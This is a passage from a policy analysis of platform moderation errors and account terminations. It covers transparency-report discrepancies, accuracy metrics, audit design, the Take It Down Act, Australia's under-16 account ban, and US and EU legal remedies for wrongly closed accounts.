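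The number of decisions in a platform's transparency report often doesn't match the number it submitted to the database either. YouTube reported about 30 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, excluding advertisements, but submitted only about 170,000 such decisions to the database. LinkedIn and Snapchat also reported more than 25 times as many as they had submitted, while Facebook's two totals differed by only about 7%. The platforms may have counted differently, and the study could not establish which totals were right.

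*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that the database contained duplicate records and wrong dates that basic checks would have caught. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites research showing that platforms formally comply but leave out many optional details that would make the records more useful. In late 2025, X typically took about a month to submit a decision to the database, although the law requires platforms to do so "without undue delay".

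### Reported error rates

The DSA also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) warned that the law did not specify what "accuracy" meant. In their reports for the first half of 2025, platforms used very different measures.

Meta measured its error rate by the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. It cautioned that it sometimes restores content for reasons other than error, and that it doesn't restore everything it removed by mistake. YouTube reported that violating videos received 0.14–0.15% of views in the second quarter. That figure reflects violating videos that YouTube missed or removed too late, and doesn't count innocent videos that it removed.

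A common template now asks for accuracy, precision and recall, the share of violations that the software finds. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' figures for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
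| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's software can be almost 100% accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations, because most posts are harmless and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them along with two harmless posts. It has made 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.995%. But its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, is 96%, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it removed, is 52%.

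YouTube's recall for user content would mean that its software found only 15 of every 10,000 violations. This is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that software first detects the vast majority of the content it acts on. YouTube may have counted only removals made without human involvement, but that is a guess. YouTube's precision is more worrying, because it appears to mean that about one in seven automatic removals was wrong.

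TikTok's figures also seem to conflict. Its precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of automatic removals were wrong, but Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204.5 million videos removed worldwide and 8.95 million reinstated, or 4.4%. A platform can't restore more innocent videos than it wrongly removed. The percentages most likely differ because the first covers automated decisions in the EU and the second covers all removals worldwide.

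Facebook's 96% likewise covers only automated moderation in the EU, while the figure of about 91% covers most of Meta's enforcement worldwide, so Meta could truthfully quote either.

The template names the right measures, but it does not require a platform to set a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that without a target, a platform can't be shown to have missed one. They also warn that a platform that calculates accuracy from appeals can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

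### Whether some people face more mistakes

Meta's report for the first half of 2025 shows that the share of automated decisions later reversed varied widely by language. On Facebook, Meta reversed 5.9% of automated decisions on ordinary posts in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Every language had a higher rate than the combined rate of 4.1%, probably because the combined rate covers more than ordinary Facebook posts.

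These differences could reflect more mistakes, more appeals or more generous reviewers. A shortage of training data might explain the Maltese figure, but it is a poor explanation for the Spanish or Italian figures.

Google Maps provides better evidence because people checked a random sample of contributions, whether or not anyone had appealed. The software's decisions were correct 88% of the time overall, 93% in English, 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. The 95% ranges for English (87–96%) and Maltese (64–79%) don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy is not always lower in small languages, as Greek and Norwegian both reached 94%.

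Even this evidence depends on how accurately people checked the sample. Google listed no Maps moderators for Maltese or Irish, although it says moderators sometimes use translation tools. If the people checking the sample also relied on translations, some of the errors attributed to the software may have been their own. The figures also combine wrongful removals with missed violations, so they don't show how often innocent people lost a review or photograph.

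Platforms have followed the language requirement unevenly. In the newer reports, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country, which combines French and Dutch speakers in Belgium. The requirement doesn't cover languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak.

None of these figures compares errors by ethnicity, religion or gender. The best evidence comes from outside tests, such as Chance and Chang's audit, in which moderation systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Such tests can reveal a weakness but can't measure how many people lose posts because of it.

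Appeals are especially unreliable for comparing groups. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two equally large groups. Users appeal 30% of the removals in the first group and 5% in the second, and reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts, which is 240 posts for the first group and 40 for the second. The platform made the same number of mistakes against both groups and corrected fewer for the second, but a count of restorations would suggest that it had treated the second group much better.

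### What an auditor should demand

An auditor should start with a random sample of account terminations, including those that nobody appealed. This sample might include too few established accounts. In the earlier example of 12 million closures, only 2% of the channels were well established, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of 1,000 terminated accounts that were well established. If 25% of these terminations were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points. At half an hour per case, reviewing this second sample would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person.

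People outside the company should label the cases. They need to speak the user's language and see the evidence, but they should not see the platform's verdict until they have given their own. Because they would be reading private material, they should work under strict confidentiality and see only what each case requires. Suspected child abuse images need specially authorised reviewers. The Concentrix audit of NCMEC's list shows that an outside company can do this work.

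The auditor should report error rates separately for each penalty, reason and range of account ages. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for hiding comments but would be much harder to defend for terminating accounts that people have used for ten years. The auditor should also report daily error estimates, which would reveal a brief fault.

The platform should set its error limits before the audit begins. It might choose very loose limits to be sure of meeting them, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring it to publish the same targets that its staff use internally and to explain any change. Small categories may contain too few cases for a reliable result, and the auditor should then report the result as uncertain instead of passing the platform.

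Finally, the auditor should measure the time from each wrongful closure to restoration. Meta's published median for Facebook and Instagram is 0.9 hours, but that is the time to decide a complaint about a post or an account, whether the user wins or loses. Even a figure limited to restored accounts could mislead, because it leaves out accounts that were never restored. If a platform restored 16 of 100 wrongly closed accounts within a day and never restored the other 84, it could truthfully report a restoration time of less than a day. The auditor should ask how many of the 100 owners had their accounts back after a day, a month and a year.

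## Legal pressure to remove, and what a wronged user can claim

An audit can show that a platform closes too many innocent users' accounts, but it gives the platform little reason to stop. Some critics think the law even gives it a reason to continue. They argue that a platform risks fines or lawsuits if it leaves unlawful material online but rarely pays anything if it removes lawful material by mistake, so platforms remove too much.

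The earlier threshold formula, which weighed wrongful actions against missed violations, also works with a company's own costs. Suppose a law sets a penalty of $53,088 for failing to remove an unlawful intimate picture after a complaint, and a platform sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the regulator will punish a failure. Leaving up an unlawful picture then has an expected cost of about $53. If removing a lawful one costs the platform $1 in lost advertising and goodwill, removal is cheaper whenever the probability that the picture is unlawful exceeds:

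1 ÷ (1 + 53) ≈ 2%

The platform would save money by granting complaints that it considers only 3% likely to be valid. If the chance of a penalty were 1 in 100,000, a complaint would have to be about 65% likely to be valid before granting it saved money. Even a huge fine therefore has little effect on a company that doesn't expect to pay it.

### The 48-hour deadline for intimate images

The penalty in this example comes from the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025 to help people whose intimate pictures are published without their consent. The act also covers AI-generated "deepfakes" (*May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*). After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and any duplicates. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). The penalty is $53,088 per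 violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

A valid request must identify the picture, carry a signature, give contact details and state in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication. These requirements exclude anonymous and incomplete requests, but they don't prove that a request is true. The act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Unlike copyright law, it doesn't provide a counter-notice for the person who posted the picture. It also sets no specific penalty for a false request.

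A politician could therefore use the act against an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and one false request could remove copies from hundreds of accounts. The short deadline is still justified, because a victim can't undo what strangers have seen. Congress could keep the deadline and let the poster contest the removal afterwards, while the picture stays offline until a person decides. This would protect lawful posts without exposing victims longer.

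The first premise is strong here, but it explains takedowns much better than terminations. The act requires a platform to remove a picture but does not require it to close the account that posted it. The duty to report child sexual abuse material does not require closing the account either.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia is a better test because its law is about accounts. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million, and a bill introduced in June 2026 would double that, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

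Platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. One child may have had several of these accounts. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 by 6 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

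Platforms can check age in three ways, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social Media Minimum Age fact sheet* (2026) defines:

| Method | Evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | How long the account has existed, interests, contacts | Adults who spend a lot of time with children |
| Estimation | Face, voice or language | People close to 16 |
| Verification | Date of birth | People without suitable documents |

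Meta's AI scans posts, comments and profiles for clues to a user's age, such as birthday celebrations and school grades, according to Meta (2026). Such a system could mistake a mother for a 14-year-old if she posts about her son's 14th birthday. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Warns of Compliance Errors as Australian Under-16 Ban Nears* (2025) reports that, before the ban began, Meta warned of a "significant" margin of error and expected to misidentify some users.

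Kiera Cronk, a 30-year-old dance teacher in Hobart, seems to have been misidentified as under 16. Briefly's *Under-16s social media ban locks business accounts of dance teacher* reports that she lost her personal and business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. She said she had tried her driver's licence, a bank card and her passport, and that the worst loss was her business login. The software may have flagged her because a dance teacher probably has many young contacts, but this is a guess.

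### How wrongly removed users return

Users whose accounts Meta removes by mistake can prove their age with a video selfie or government ID, which Meta's partner Yoti checks. eSafety's *Information from age-restricted platforms* says Snapchat keeps locked accounts for three years, so a child can reopen one after turning 16. Platforms must offer an alternative to government ID, and eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* says a company that insists on government ID can be fined up to A$49.5 million. eSafety also expects platforms to review mistakes and let children download their data.

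Estimating age from a selfie is least reliable for people close to 16. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five. If the software wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. But extra attempts also help 16-year-olds whom the software wrongly rejects. It would be better to switch to a stronger check, such as a bank record, after a few attempts.

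### What the Australian regulator found

Australia's experience suggests that large fines do not simply make platforms remove too many accounts. In March 2026, eSafety said it had received some complaints from people aged 16 or over about being locked out, but saw no widespread problem. Many children also kept their accounts. Among parents whose child had had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, between 64% and 69% said the child still had it. The most common reason parents gave was that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

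Some platforms made it harder for parents to get a child's account closed than to keep it open. They asked parents who reported their own child for proof, such as a lawyer's letter, but did not ask for the same proof from parents who vouched that a child was 16.

The evidence about wrongly blocked adults is weaker than the evidence about missed children because it comes largely from public complaints, and someone who gets an account back with a selfie may never complain. The survey of parents took place within two months of the law's start, but a larger eSafety study also found only a modest change by March, with the share of under-16s with an account falling from 52.4% to 42.1%.

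The law's design partly explains this. A platform doesn't break it just because some children still have accounts. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must show that a company failed to set up appropriate systems. Companies therefore have much less reason to worry about each doubtful account than if they were fined for every child they missed, and they also earn money from teenagers.

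The pressure may still have worked slowly. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts before the law took effect and roughly 250,000 more by the end of June 2026. It then removed almost 790,000 in about five months, four times the previous monthly rate. By then the regulator was investigating five platforms and the government had proposed higher fines. Legal pressure is probably only part of the explanation, because Meta had also improved its detection and some children may have signed up again. If 1% of Meta's 1.5 million removals were wrong, about 15,000 people would have had to prove their age to return.

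The law may not last. Australia's highest court heard challenges to it in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

### American law often protects both mistakes

Platforms in the United States face much less legal pressure to remove content than critics often assume. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, which usually protects the company whether it leaves harmful material online or removes harmless material.

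In December 2025 a judge relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment to dismiss a suit by parents and advocates who said that TikTok and Google had faulty tools for reporting videos (Hughes, 2025, *Case alleging Google, TikTok used faulty moderation tools dismissed by US judge*). In February 2026 another court protected X after someone uploaded a performer's commercial pornography without his consent, as the law professor Goldman explains in *Section 230’s Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More*.

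Section 230's protection has limits, and a few courts have refused to apply it to scam advertisements on Facebook. In August 2026 an appeals court allowed thousands of lawsuits to proceed against companies whose social media products are alleged to be harmful and addictive. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that the court rejected the companies' appeals as premature, without deciding whether they were liable. Many of these suits concern product design, so closing more innocent users' accounts would not obviously help companies avoid them.

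### Why suits over closed accounts usually fail

The second premise has much better support. In a California case that Goldman describes, a businessman named Weiss had advertised financial services on Google since 2015. Google suspended his advertisements several times, then permanently in 2024. In March 2026 an appeals court ruled that section 230 protected the decision whatever Google's reason, even if Google had misjudged his business.

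A month later, Meta won a suit brought by the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate, who had lost six Instagram accounts. Goldman writes in *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* that this case also failed under section 230, like dozens before it.

Contract terms can defeat a claim even when section 230 doesn't. A livestreamer named Thompson said that the social network Tagged had disabled his account and stolen $10,000 from him. Tagged relied on a part of section 230 that protects restrictions made in good faith. The court wouldn't dismiss the case on that ground, because it didn't yet know why Tagged had acted and theft might rule out good faith. Thompson still lost because the court held that he didn't own his account and that Tagged's terms let it terminate accounts and excluded damages.

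The third obstacle is platforms' own right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects posts for a feed such as Facebook's. A state would therefore struggle to force Facebook to carry a banned user's posts. Courts have also used this reasoning against individual users. In *Castronuova v. Meta*, a court held that section 230 and the First Amendment protected decisions to restrict accounts, according to Goldman's *Facebook and Twitter Defeat Account Termination Lawsuit*.

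The case for this protection is much stronger for a public feed than for private email or photographs. The Supreme Court suggested that delivering direct messages may involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, and left such services for later cases. A law requiring Google to return a user's family photographs would be easier to defend than one requiring YouTube to recommend that user's videos.

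### When the accusation is false

A user falsely labelled as an abuser faces the same obstacles. A creator named Hall sued YouTube over, among other things, a seven-day suspension in February 2025 for allegedly having "sexualized a minor", an accusation he said was false. YouTube relied on its terms of service and section 230, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither defence requires YouTube to show that the accusation was true.

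Defamation law is unlikely to help, because it generally requires the company to have made the accusation to someone else, and a termination notice normally goes only to the user. Google did report the two fathers it wrongly suspected to NCMEC, but US law bars most suits over such reports unless the company acted with malice or committed intentional misconduct. Protecting the report itself is sensible, because a company that feared lawsuits might not report a child in danger. That concern is a much weaker reason to protect a company's refusal to reopen the account after the police have found that no crime occurred.

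Users might have a stronger claim if a platform broke a specific promise. The court in Weiss's case noted that he was challenging how Google enforced its general policies, not the breach of a promise it had made to him. If a platform's terms guaranteed that a person would review every termination, a user could argue that the platform broke the contract by letting software decide alone, which gives companies a reason not to offer that guarantee.

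### Whether platforms respond to the difference

Legal risk can lead a company to remove more content. Goldman points out that Google had good reason to suspend Weiss's advertisements if it feared they were scams, since it might have been liable for running them. Meta's faster removals in Australia are also consistent with this.

In January 2025, Meta decided to raise its thresholds for removing content, and it then removed much less, although no new law had made wrongful removals more expensive. Commercial or political considerations evidently outweighed any legal reason to keep removing so much.

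Platforms have a commercial reason to keep innocent users, but it can be weak for any single user. If an average account brings in $60 a year, 100,000 wrongful closures cost the company $6 million a year, which might justify a better classifier. But if a thorough appeal costs $100, the company may not think it worth paying for one to restore a single account.

In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a related argument from a man whom Google had reported for child sexual abuse material. He argued that section 230 encouraged Google to scan his photographs on the state's behalf, but the court held that the law doesn't "require, reward, or incentivize scanning". The ruling is weak evidence about what motivates companies, because the court was deciding whether Google had acted for the government.

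Unequal liability therefore convincingly explains removals of intimate images and other material covered by special rules, including much copyright enforcement. It is a poor general explanation for account closures. No law required Apple to lock a man out of his photographs over a gift card, or Meta to suspend a protest group. In most American cases, a platform faces little liability whether it wrongly removes something or wrongly leaves it up. The law therefore doesn't push platforms to close innocent users' accounts, but it also gives them little reason to reopen those accounts.

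### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

European users have more legal grounds for a claim, starting with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. That probably covers the loss of an account that provides a person's income, but not the loss of a single comment.

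Where Article 22 applies, a company may still terminate an account automatically if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the user has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must then let the user get human review, give their side and contest the decision.

A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve an automated decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an account termination might still fall under Article 22 if the moderator who approves it routinely follows a classifier's score.

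A Belgian court has applied the rule to Meta. Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing politician, complained that the company had secretly reduced the reach of his posts, which is called shadow banning. In June 2024 the Court of Appeal in Ghent ruled that the practice breached Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing users, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) adds that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy policy wasn't enough, and that Meta's other automated penalties were also unlawful. The court examined only the penalties for which Vandendriessche had sought something concrete, such as damages or the return of deleted posts. Closing a politician's account should also count as a significant effect if a shadow ban can.

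### European courts that ruled for users

Other courts have used contract and competition law. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a case in which a user reproduced a statement by Daesh (Islamic State) and added context. The court held that merely reproducing the statement was not an endorsement, so Meta had no suitable reason to suspend or close the account and had broken its contract. The court also found a term about notifying users of such closures unfair. In the United States, by contrast, Thompson's claim failed because of his contract.

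In Germany, Facebook's software misclassified an association's photograph of indigenous people as nudity, and Meta blocked the association's account in 2021 without explanation. The Düsseldorf Regional Court ruled that blocking a business user without proper justification broke competition law, according to CAIDP's *National Court Decision on Facebook*. This reasoning may help businesses more than ordinary users.

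Meta deactivated the accounts of Ariadne Nouka, a lawyer, without warning, and a Greek court issued a temporary injunction requiring the company to restore them, as Protothema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user’s Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025) reports. Injunctions are especially useful here because a user may lose customers every day while waiting for a final judgment. They are also binding, unlike the decisions of Europe's out-of-court dispute bodies.

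The GDPR and the Digital Services Act both let people claim compensation for breaches, but someone who can prove only a small financial loss may spend more on a lawyer than they recover. One of the users who won in Europe was a lawyer, which probably helped. These victories show that users can win there, but they don't show that most do.

### A right to take the data

A right to export data would be the easiest American reform to justify, because it wouldn't require a platform to keep anyone as a customer. Europeans already have much of this right. Austria's Supreme Court held that Meta's own download tool was not enough and ordered the company to give the privacy campaigner Max Schrems a complete copy of his personal data within 14 days, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful*.

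Critics fear that such rights would help spammers and abusers, but a spammer gains little from a copy of his old advertisements. If an account owner is suspected of child abuse, the platform could withhold the suspect images, but it would have to check the remaining files for illegal material before releasing them, so the export might take longer.

### Compensation for slow corrections

Compensation would give platforms a reason to correct mistakes quickly. Suppose a law required a platform to pay the owner of an established account $20 for each day of a wrongful closure, starting on the eighth day. A platform that wrongly closed 10,000 such accounts and restored them all within a week would pay nothing. If it took 180 days, it would pay:

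10,000 × 173 × $20 = $34.6 million

Spammers might file false claims, but a small fee refunded only to winners could discourage them, much as a deposit could discourage false copyright claims. Poor users would need a waiver, which some spammers would also try to use. Fixed daily compensation would be far too low for someone who lost a business, so it should not replace an ordinary claim for larger losses.

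### Liability for reckless termination

Goldman makes a stronger objection to wider liability. If courts could punish a platform both for running a scam advertisement and for removing a legitimate one, the platform would have to get every decision "just right", which he calls impossible. This is a good reason not to make platforms pay for every honest mistake, especially when they have to act within hours.

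This argument is less persuasive against liability for recklessness, meaning that a company ignored clear evidence that it was probably wrong. Google's first decision about the father was probably not reckless, because its reviewers honestly mistook his photographs for abuse. Refusing to look again after receiving the police report might have been. A platform could protect itself by having a new reviewer consider the evidence and record the reasons for the decision, even if that decision was still wrong.

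Congress would have to limit section 230 for this to work, and platforms would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment. The law would be more likely to survive if it covered private files and fair procedures, but left companies free to choose which posts they recommend.

### Special duties for essential accounts

Some accounts are so important that closing one is like cutting off a person's phone and post. A law could define these accounts by their use, for example as a person's main email, phone service or way of signing in to other companies' services. It could require a platform to give 30 days' notice before closing one, unless delay would put someone in danger.

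An abuser could use those 30 days to contact victims, and a fraudster could use them to move money. The platform could therefore block outgoing messages immediately but let the account receive email and security codes while the owner switched to another provider. In a suspected hijacking, it would have to withhold the codes until it had verified the owner, because the hijacker might use them to get into the owner's bank account.

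Companies might respond by refusing essential services to people they consider risky, or by charging everyone more. Limiting the duty to large companies and long-held accounts would make this less likely and exclude most disposable spam accounts. It would also exclude some people with newer accounts, including teenagers and new immigrants, who may depend on them just as much.
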